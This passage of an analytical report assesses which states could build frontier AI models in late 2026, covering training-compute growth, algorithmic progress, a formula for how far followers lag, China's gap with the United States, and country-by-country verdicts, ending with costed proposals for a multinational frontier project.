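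The research firm Augur sorted 12 countries and blocs into groups. Its study, described in *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026), covers energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It examines how much control each country has over its AI capabilities (autonomy) and whether it could sustain them through a shock (resilience). The United States and China count as fully sovereign. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are partially sovereign, the EU and the United Kingdom are beginning to reduce their dependence, and Israel, Singapore and Australia remain largely dependent. Singapore and Israel nevertheless rank third and seventh in the Global AI Index, so a high rank there is a poor guide to how much control a country has over its supplies.

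Mulani says both superpowers offer their partners "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", meaning AI capability on terms that tie the buyer to the seller's technology. China sells finance, data centres, cloud services and applications as a package, while the United States has mostly exported the components separately. CNAS's findings fit this description, since governments that build their own data centres to escape American cloud companies usually fill them with American chips.

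The label "fully sovereign" is too generous, however, since Mulani also finds that no country can avoid the supply chain's chokepoints. The Gulf states' ranking above Britain is also a questionable guide to who could build a frontier model. Energy and hosted computing power probably raised their ranking, but they still need American licences for their chips.

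## How the requirement has risen since 2020

The ratio of a state's resources to a project's needs is useful only if the figure for those needs is current, and for frontier AI that figure changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Five years later, Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many. Developers in several countries matched GPT-3 within 18 months, but most of those countries have since fallen far behind.

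### Who kept up, and when

The last column of the table compares each run with the largest known language-model run of its day.

| Date | Country | Model (developer) | Training operations | Share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | United States | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.2 × 10^23 | Largest |
| August 2021 | Israel | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 3.2 × 10^23 | Equal |
| September 2021 | South Korea | HyperCLOVA 82B (Naver) | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1/2 |
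| September 2021 | China | Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | 2.6 × 10^23 | 4/5 |
| December 2021 | United Kingdom | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 3/5 |
| April 2022 | United States | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Largest |
| August 2022 | China | GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/8 |
| March 2023 | United States | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Largest |
| September 2023 | United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1/5 |
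| July 2024 | France | Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2/5 |
| January 2025 | China | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1/12 |
| July 2025 | United States | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Largest |
| November 2025 | China | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1/120 |
| October 2026 | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | perhaps 2.5 × 10^25 | 1/20 at most |

The training compute figures up to 2022 are six operations multiplied by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, both as published by developers. Most later figures are Epoch AI estimates. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rough calculation that assumes 40 trillion training tokens.

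The field was widest in 2021, when an Israeli start-up, a Korean search company and a Chinese server maker all trained models of roughly GPT-3's scale. Britain had reached this level earlier. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the first two AI systems to pass 10^23 operations were DeepMind's Go-playing programs of 2017.

The field then narrowed sharply. PaLM took eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3, and GPT-4, released 11 months later, took eight times as much as PaLM. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, longer than any model since. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks to Chinese developers in the autumn of 2022. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had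 not come from China, which had had models the size of GPT-3 for a year.

In 2024 developers in more countries caught up with GPT-4's scale. Mistral Large 2 matched GPT-4's training computation after 16 months, about as long as foreign developers had needed to match GPT-3. Two Chinese models, Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus, used more computation than GPT-4, and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained a model with about half as much as GPT-4. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, all from developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, if Google DeepMind counts as American.

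Since then, foreign models have fallen much further behind in computation than in test scores. Grok 3 and Grok 4 put the largest training runs far beyond foreign developers' reach, and no foreign model with a published estimate by the end of 2025 had used much more than a tenth of Grok 3's computation. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was only about four months behind in capability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind.

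SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says the gap between open and closed models follows a cycle. A leading laboratory finds a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and pulls ahead. Others then work out how it was done and close the gap. This fits the record since 2023 fairly well. It also means that followers will look stronger if the lag is measured just before a breakthrough than if it is measured just after.

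### Growth at the top

Training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval: four to six), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. At that rate, the requirement doubles every five months. The estimate is based on the five largest models at each date. Growth between the records set by GPT-3 and Grok 4 alone was a little over fourfold a year.

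Developers have increased training computation fivefold a year by using more and better chips and training for longer. Chips deliver about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so this growth raises training costs about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports.

It is unclear whether the trend has held since July 2025. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still Grok 4. Another 17 months of fivefold annual growth would put the record at about 5 × 10^27 operations by now. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November, could complete such a run in a little over three months, and a developer may have done one without publishing the details. But developers do not always make the largest run they can. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training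 a smaller model.

### How fast methods improve

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes the usual estimate of algorithmic progress from earlier work, which is 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a similar rate to calculate that a training run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

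Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold a year, while direct comparisons between models range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, estimates tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold.

The simplest method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a line through them. Few models have both a reliable score and a known amount of computation, so the line may rest on three or four points. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. OpenAI was probably just more efficient than xAI, but a line through these two models would imply improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million,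 a year. More complex statistical models often assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which this example contradicts.

For followers, the more relevant rate is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, below that average.

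Small developers may not get these gains in full, because some of them grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To match the transformer's results, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation at 10^15 operations and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the gain from all improvements exceeds 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

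That is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations. But if it is even roughly right, much of the gain that analysts attribute to better methods comes from training at larger scale. A state with a small cluster would then gain less from copying the leaders' methods than the headline rates imply.

### Two lines moving apart

The cost of matching the leader has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of 4.2 a year, because methods have improved 2.8-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold. The table applies both rates, starting from a frontier run that costs $100 million.

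| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the current leader | $100 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Reaching the original level | $100 million | $24 million | $6 million | $1.4 million |

After three years, the two costs differ by a factor of about 3,000, so advisers with different thresholds in mind will give opposite answers when a government asks whether it can "afford frontier AI".

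*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using models to achieve a given benchmark score is also falling, by five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a drop of about threefold a year to better methods. This rate is similar to the training estimates, but it supports them only indirectly because it concerns the cost of running models.

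### Who could repeat GPT-4

Repeating GPT-4's training run would take about 5,800 H100s for 100 days. Renting them at two dollars an hour each would cost $28 million, and buying them would cost roughly $170 million to $290 million at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices.

The United States, China and France have already made training runs of this size. Britain could do one on Isambard-AI in three and a half months. South Korea's SK Telecom would need just over a year with the 1,536 chips it used for A.X K1, or a quarter of that time if it rented four times as many. Canada, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates also have developers that have pre-trained models, and each country could obtain 5,800 chips, though the UAE would need American permission. Saudi Arabia has got halfway to this size. This count of ten states is probably too low, because Germany and Israel also have the researchers and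 the money.

Matching GPT-4's capability is much easier than repeating its training run. If methods have improved 2.8-fold a year since March 2023, matching it now takes about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, not much more than GPT-3 took. About 130 H100s could do that in 100 days for about $600,000. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of single-digit millions for reproducing a 2023 model is safer for planning, since a first attempt may well fail. At either price, the main obstacle is finding a competent team. A government that only wants to use such a model can download a better one for free.

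GPT-4-level capability has therefore spread from one company to dozens of potential builders in less than four years. The level the leaders reach in 2026 may spread the same way, though the starting cost is higher.

### A simple estimate of the lag

The growth rates also give a rough estimate of how far behind a developer with less computation should be. Suppose that the leader's computation grows by a factor g each year and that better methods make each operation a times as productive. The leader's effective computation then grows by g × a a year, and over L years by (g × a)^L. A follower with the same methods and 1/k of the computation is where the leader was when that growth equals k. Solving for L gives

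L = ln k / ln(g × a)

Growth in computation is fivefold in the next table, and the two columns use the older and newer estimates of improvement in methods.

| Follower's share of the leader's computation | Lag if a = 2.8 | Lag if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A third | 5 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 10 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 21 months | 14 months |

The lag depends on the logarithm of k, so even a very large difference in computation produces a modest delay. In the first column, each halving of the follower's computation adds only about three months. On this estimate, export controls that halved China's computing power would extend the United States' lead by about three months. The formula is less reliable for a very small follower, which could not run the experiments needed to use the leader's methods at all.

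### Why China is closer than the formula suggests

China has about a ninth or a tenth of America's computing power, which implies a lag of roughly 10 months at the older rate of improvement. Its average lag on Epoch AI's index was seven months up to the end of 2025. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the latest open-weight comparison gives about three months.

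Faster improvement in methods could explain the seven-month average lag, which is exactly what a tenfold improvement a year would produce, but it cannot plausibly explain the recent figures. A five-month lag would require methods to improve about 50-fold a year, the very top of Epoch AI's range, and a three-month lag would require 2,000-fold.

Another possibility is that Chinese developers have more computation than the national figures show. If rented chips raised their share of the world's capacity to 20 per cent, against 72 per cent for the United States, the formula would give a lag of about six months. But this explanation fits individual models badly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. That tenfold difference should have meant a lag of seven to 10 months, but R1 was only about four months behind.

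Copying explains R1 better. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computation. Something similar had happened in biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. American developers also benefit from copying Chinese ideas.

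Distillation helps the follower more clearly. If it makes each operation about three times as effective, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation performs as if it had nearly a third. The expected lag then falls to between three and a half and five and a half months, depending on the rate of improvement, a range that includes the estimate for Kimi K3. scaling01 also found that the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than the American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025. The Chinese laboratories may have begun distilling on a large scale then, but they could equally have begun training for the tests in that index.

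Part of the difference is probably a measurement error. On tests with private questions, open models trailed by eight to ten months, close to the lag the formula gives without distillation. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, but none covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's preliminary tests, the model still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

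In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented that estimate and the launch of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the launch benchmarks could not test the estimate, and government testers later found Kimi K3 well behind at cyber-attack.

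The most likely explanation is a combination of distillation, rapid copying and benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' capabilities. Distillation and copying depend on the leading developers continuing to release new models. If they stopped, China's lag at new levels of capability would probably move back towards 10 months.

### Will the line keep rising?

The evidence that the requirement is rising comes from construction already under way. Pilz and colleagues projected that by June 2030 the leading AI supercomputer would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete 2 × 10^29 operations in about nine and a half months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected frontier runs of that size, 400 times that of Grok 4's, in 2030. Very few states, and no university or start-up,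 could pay for such a run.

Several limits could slow the growth before then. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will reach a year around 2029, with a 90 per cent range of 2026 to 2036. Few developers would wait longer than that, because their methods and chips would be out of date by the end. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. The quarterly supply of new computing capacity is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading laboratories cannot keep increasing their share of it for long.

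Slower growth would help middle powers in one way, since a budget that reached the frontier would remain sufficient for longer. But if growth in computation fell to 2.5-fold a year, a follower that stayed at a tenth of the leader's computation would lag by 14 months instead of 10, because it would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

Better methods would bring followers closer to the leader only if they favoured developers with fewer chips, but the evidence on scale suggests they favour those with more. The largest uncertainty is how AI that does research will affect the gap. Epoch AI notes that the leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

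Open weights lower the requirement only for states that want to use or adapt a model. Their availability also depends on a few companies continuing to release them. Baidu opened its ERNIE models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. If the strongest Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights, many countries that now look only months behind would have no model near the frontier to build on.

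Forecasts of the gap between the United States and China differ mainly because they use different tests. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01's trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for each test's difficulty, the lines never cross. scaling01 also expects a Chinese model to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, around March 2027. That 11-month delay would be much longer than the lag measured on past models, because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier American trend.

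A forecast based on chips suggests that the gap between the United States and China will change slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, reports the AI Futures Project's assumption that the United States has 87 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and China 11 per cent, and that the split will be 84 to 16 by the end of the decade. In the lag formula, with a = 2.8 and fivefold growth, this shortens China's expected delay by only about two months. The forecast is far worse for all other countries, whose combined share would fall from about 2 per cent to almost nothing. Europe 2031 disputes this fall because it doubts that all Western computing power will be in the United States.

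Given the data centres under construction, the relative line will probably keep rising until at least 2028, and more slowly after that. The fixed line will keep falling even if the leaders stop. If they halted at today's level, a follower with a tenth of their computation would reach that level in about 14 months, provided it increased its computation 2.5-fold a year and methods improved 2.8-fold a year. If methods also stopped improving, because nobody was training at the frontier, the follower would need about two and a half years.

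## Which states fall on each side of the line in late 2026

The United States and China are the only frontier holders in December 2026. About a dozen other states have at least one of the things a frontier programme needs, and a few have most of them. To compare these states fairly, an analyst has to specify a project and a deadline, because a state with good prospects over ten years may have none over three.

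### One test for every state

The project here is a programme that could match the leading models by the end of 2029 and keep up for several years afterwards. It needs:

- a resident developer that has trained a large general-purpose model from scratch
- at least 400,000 H100-equivalents under one management, roughly what a year of research around a run the size of Grok 4's requires
- a supply of new chips that no foreign government could stop, except at great cost to itself
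- a few hundred people who have worked on very large training runs and would join the project
- about $24 billion a year for research computing, and two or three gigawatts of power, for at least three years

The chip figure is a minimum, since OpenAI already had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The verdicts below are judgements. The binding input is the one that would hold a state back longest if its government decided to spend heavily. We don't list today's largest shortage because it would be chips in nearly every row, as no state outside the top two is known to have 400,000 chips in a project of its own.

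| State | Strongest input | Binding input | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips in single projects | None now; Taiwanese factories in a war | Frontier holder | High |
| China | Laboratories and staff | Chips | Frontier holder | Fairly high |
| France | Laboratory | Chips in one project | Second-tier | High |
| South Korea | Several laboratories; memory chips | Chips in one project | Second-tier | High |
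| United Kingdom | Experienced staff | A laboratory it controls | Second-tier | High |
| Germany | Public computing power; money | Laboratory | Second-tier | Medium |
| Japan | Money; chip access | Experienced staff | Second-tier | Medium |
| Canada | Laboratory; chip access | Money | Second-tier | Medium |
| United Arab Emirates | Money and power | Renewal of chips | Second-tier | Medium |
| India | Engineers | Money for chips | Second-tier, borderline | Low |
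| Israel | Researchers | Money | Second-tier, borderline | Low |
| Saudi Arabia | Money and power | Experienced staff | Second-tier, borderline | Low |
| Singapore | Researchers per head | Laboratory | Dependent | Medium |
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | Laboratory | Dependent | Medium |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Laboratory | Dependent | High |
| Russia | Power | Chips | Dependent | Low |

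### The United States

The United States passes every part of the test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier models, and Meta has caught up with them, so the country would still pass if any one of them failed. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 per cent. If that share still held at the end of 2025, Google alone had more than three million H100-equivalents, eight times the minimum.

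The United States would most plausibly fail the test because of a war over Taiwan, which could stop chip deliveries regardless of what any government wanted.

### China: frontier holder or close follower?

China easily clears the line on laboratories, staff and electricity, but is closer to it on funding. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on capital investment in 2025. Still, Alibaba is only one company, and the Chinese state could make up the difference.

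Chips are the main difficulty. The AI Futures Project gives DeepSeek barely 1 per cent of the world's computing power, which would have been some 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half the minimum. Domestic production may also be lower than Epoch AI estimates. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. This equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. At the bottom of the Institute's range, a year of Huawei's output would not supply one programme of the minimum size.

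China could get round this by pooling its computing power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Beijing puts two-thirds of the country's computing power into one national project. At the end of 2025, that share would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The government would have to take most of the chips owned by Alibaba, Tencent and other companies, and it has shown no sign of doing so. China passes on renewal in a limited sense, since foreign governments can reduce the quantity and quality of its chip supply but can't stop it.

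Some analysts nevertheless see China as a close follower that depends on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, attribute Chinese capability partly to domestic chips, staff and data, and partly to American inputs: smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers, and research help from American models. They single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a great deal and American developers could act against it. If they are right, China's lag should grow as the American inputs become harder to get. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

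Chinese developers also have strengths of their own. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, analysts also credit their efficiency with limited computing power. They publish more than their American rivals, and *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that this openness helps Chinese laboratories improve faster. An American crackdown on distillation would not affect that exchange. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. This makes China hard to eliminate as a competitor, although its dozens of laboratories have to share too few chips.

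Both sides could be right about the facts and China would still count as a frontier holder, because a frontier holder only has to stay close to the frontier and be able to continue. That would change only if China fell away from the frontier after losing its American inputs. A tenfold disadvantage in computation with no distillation implies a lag of about ten months, which would still leave China well ahead of any third country. If the lag stayed above a year for two or three generations of models, "close follower" would be the better description.

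For an agreement on restraint, it matters more what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down, which is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer ask. Chinese developers would soon have nothing new to distill. But they would still reach the level where the Americans had paused. By then they would have their own laboratories and at least some of their own chips, and no technical barrier would keep them from going further.

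### France, South Korea and Canada: laboratories short of scale

France has the best laboratory outside the United States and China. In October 2026 Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The company trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The model scores 49.8 per cent on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, ahead of recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In blind ratings, professional programmers preferred its code to Kimi K3's but liked Claude Opus 5's best. Other results are much weaker. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores 28.3 per cent, less than half the score of either Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6 Astra.

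The cluster that trained Mistral's model equals about 9,500 H100s, roughly a fortieth of the minimum. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need ten months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Mistral has since raised €3 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, but Anthropic spends about that much on computing in a month. France is firmly in the second tier, though a single decision could change its position faster than any other state's, if the government or the European Union gave Mistral a cluster thirty or forty times larger.

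South Korea belongs in the second tier as clearly as France does. It has several teams where France has one leading company, but its best model is somewhat weaker. Its models have been small by frontier standards. According to CNAS, SK Telecom spent 73 days pre-training A.X K1 on at most 1,536 chips. More money would help. South Korea also makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that every chip designer is short of, so Seoul could use its memory supply to bargain for earlier access to Nvidia's chips, which France can't do.

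Canada has Cohere, many good researchers and unrestricted access to American chips. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* puts Cohere's annual revenue at $240 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in less than a day and a half. Canada could build a strong model if its government paid for one, but the cost of keeping up would be a greater burden for it than for France or Britain. The best guess is that Canada belongs in the second tier.

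### The United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore: researchers without a national laboratory

Britain has more people with frontier experience than any other country outside the top two, but most of them work for Google. CNAS's August 2026 update lists the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Taiwan among the few places whose governments run programmes in computing power, models and data at once. Britain's programmes are small, and a British project would have to start a laboratory almost from nothing, then persuade people to leave Google DeepMind for it. That is feasible within a few years, so Britain is in the second tier, and it is unlikely to move higher unless DeepMind separates from Google.

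Israel is on the border between the second tier and dependence. An Israeli start-up matched GPT-3 in 2021, and the country still has the researchers to train a large model. Money would be the problem, because $24 billion a year is about 4 per cent of Israel's output. The government also has other priorities. Chatham House describes Israel's strategy as highly securitised, with investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare, and much of that work doesn't need a leading general-purpose model.

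Singapore is probably a dependent state, however well it uses AI, because it has neither a laboratory that trains large models nor a secure supply of chips. It is about as rich as Israel and has a higher concentration of researchers, but CNAS finds that a government-backed Singaporean model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and local buyers now need an American licence for advanced chips.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia: money that runs on American licences

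The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It has trained its own models, and the United States permits it to import more chips a year than a frontier programme needs. The UAE is in the second tier for as long as that permission lasts, and perhaps for a year or two longer if it has built up a large stock of chips under Emirati control by then.

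Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN has more than $100 billion in planned investment and a target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would power two million of them, as many as all of China had at the end of 2025. Most of this is still only planned. Saudi developers have also achieved less than Emirati ones. The main exception is a model that the oil company Aramco trained with half as much computation as GPT-4. The kingdom would need American licences for the chips and foreigners for much of the team. Its place in the second tier is doubtful and depends on how much of HUMAIN's programme it builds.

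### Japan, Germany and India: large economies without a leading laboratory

Germany has a large public supercomputer but no AI laboratory of comparable scale. The supercomputer, Jupiter, has 24,000 chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. If each is about as fast as an H100, Jupiter could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in less than four weeks, or reach California's threshold in four months. Mistral's cluster for Large 4 had less than half Jupiter's computing power. But Aleph Alpha, once Germany's leading developer, failed to keep up and moved from foundation models into consulting, according to Sacra. Germany could fund a new laboratory or invite a foreign one to use Jupiter. It fits in the second tier, though it is uncertain whether a good enough team would come.

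Japan has more money than Germany's AI programmes have had, and firms there can buy American chips without a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its policy as "selective fallback", which means using domestic models for particular purposes while continuing to use foreign ones. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that this is the right approach for Germany and Japan, which should keep their own models available in case foreign access fails and leave the frontier to others. Japan's distance from the frontier is therefore partly a choice. If the government changed its mind, it would find plenty of engineers, but few who have managed a very large training run.

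India added four government-backed computing programmes in the first half of 2026. Foreign capital and chips still support much of its effort, including a supercomputer that the UAE is financing. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that India judges its programme by how useful the models are in Indian languages, health and education, and does not aim to match the leaders. Its engineers could probably build a much larger model than Sarvam's, but it is less clear whether the country would pay for the chips year after year, so its second-tier placement is tentative.

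### Taiwan, the Netherlands and Russia

Taiwan and the Netherlands have great leverage over chip supply but no leading laboratory. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that such leverage is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where a few companies hold advanced AI that nobody can copy. Taiwan has some public models, including a new one for its financial sector, so a larger effort is possible. The Netherlands would be much more likely to contribute to a European project than to start one alone.

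Outsiders know least about Russia. The bank Sber and the search company Yandex train their own language models, and the country has plenty of electricity. But it has no chip designer equivalent to Huawei, and American rules shut it out of the legal market for advanced chips. It could buy from smugglers or from China, which doesn't have enough chips for itself. A frontier programme in Russia is very unlikely, but a secret programme of moderate size is harder to rule out, so confidence in the verdict is low.

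### Could the second tier build a model together?

The individual verdicts match the conclusion Woodward and Rogoyski reached in August 2026, that no state outside the United States and China is "credibly on a path to independent frontier capability". They think the stronger national programmes achieve the more modest result of controlling how AI runs in the country, on what data and under whose law, with a fallback if access fails. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute likewise expects that most states will never be able to build or sustain frontier infrastructure alone.

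Abecassis and colleagues don't dispute this. Their *Blueprint* of November 2025 rates "national champions" as behind the frontier and too fragmented to catch up. They argue that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so states can jointly fund a model that none could afford alone.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what this would take, though Leicht offers the figures as order-of-magnitude guesses. Leicht sets out the project in full but predicts that it won't happen.

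| Item, over four years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers until the clusters open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
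| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

Leicht's project would cost about half a trillion dollars. Spread over four years, that is about half of one per cent of the combined annual output of the European Union, Canada and Australia, the members Leicht considers most likely. They could afford it, but the EU's commitment to gigafactories, which the *Blueprint* relies on, covers only about a twentieth of the sum. The project would also compete with defence and pensions for funding, and no treasury has yet shown interest in lending that much to a laboratory with no customers. The *Blueprint* cites DeepSeek and Mistral as precedents for managing with less. Both got good results on smaller budgets, but neither took the lead, so they are better evidence that a state could follow the frontier this way than that it could reach it.

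**Chips.** Leicht's figure of three million Blackwell-class chips is six times what the EU's five gigafactories would hold at 100,000 each. Their combined 500,000 would exceed the 400,000 minimum on paper, if the member states could run them as one programme. Buying either quantity would be hard. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* forecasts that AI chips will take 90 per cent of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2027, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Nvidia and the large cloud companies also hold wafer and memory contracts running several years ahead, which a newcomer couldn't soon match.

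The *Blueprint* concedes in its notes that computing power in practice means American chips, and that its plans assume continued access to them. Leicht doubts that a government which withheld Fable 5 from its allies over cybersecurity would keep selling them the chips to build their own. Under a proposed "coercion shield", the coalition would stop exporting lithography machines and raw materials if the United States stopped selling it chips, and Nvidia would lobby for a settlement to save its business.

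This might deter a half-hearted embargo. But the United States could halt chip deliveries at once, whereas existing factories would keep running for some time without new Dutch machines, unless ASML also stopped maintaining the old ones. A ban on memory would hurt much sooner, but South Korea makes the memory, and Leicht doubts that it would join. Access to AI agents is another weak point, because the best ones are American and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building competitors.

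The governance in both proposals is meant to avoid the usual faults of international projects. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities run by leaders who can act quickly, with member governments supervising them. Their models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Leicht goes further and proposes a company organised like existing frontier laboratories, with a senior official from each country to keep politicians informed but at a distance.

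Keeping members is a bigger problem for the coalition than its structure. The United States could offer any one member data centres and guaranteed access to its models in return for leaving. Chatham House thinks committing to one superpower is the most coherent strategy for many middle powers anyway. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to side with the United States because they need American protection. The coalition would then lack Britain's experienced researchers and South Korea's memory chips, two of the things it needs most. To prevent this, Leicht proposes requiring members to irrevocably commit most of their money and computing power in advance. That may be unacceptable to governments that have so far agreed only to looser cooperation, such as the technology alliance Canada and Germany signed in February 2026.

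Leicht thinks the project could release a frontier model about two years after launch. Meta needed 16 months even with its data centres already in place, and new ones take at least two years to build in France and longer in Germany. The two-year schedule therefore depends on renting chips and taking over machines like Jupiter in the meantime. Governments sometimes build quickly under pressure, as Germany did in 2022 when it finished terminals for imported gas within ten months. Still, three to four years from a firm decision seems more likely, and nobody has made that decision.

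A determined coalition could probably build one model near the frontier by about 2030, provided the United States kept selling it chips. Keeping up with the frontier after that would be harder, and on present evidence, no coalition close to the necessary size will form.

A smaller version is more plausible, but the two proposals differ sharply on whether it would be worth having. Leicht argues that a project that only follows the frontier is pointless, because second place offers no protection if the United States restricts its best models, and importing them is cheaper if it doesn't. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires the essay but worries that the cost it gives will become an excuse for doing nothing. Abecassis and colleagues expect even a failed attempt to bring back researchers and leave behind useful data and infrastructure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes pooling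 resources for industrial AI instead, where American companies are less entrenched. Leicht's argument is stronger if the aim is independence from Washington. But a half-sized project would still give its members a stronger laboratory and perhaps 100,000 chips in one place, which matters a good deal to anyone drafting limits on what states may train.

### Which verdicts change at a fixed level

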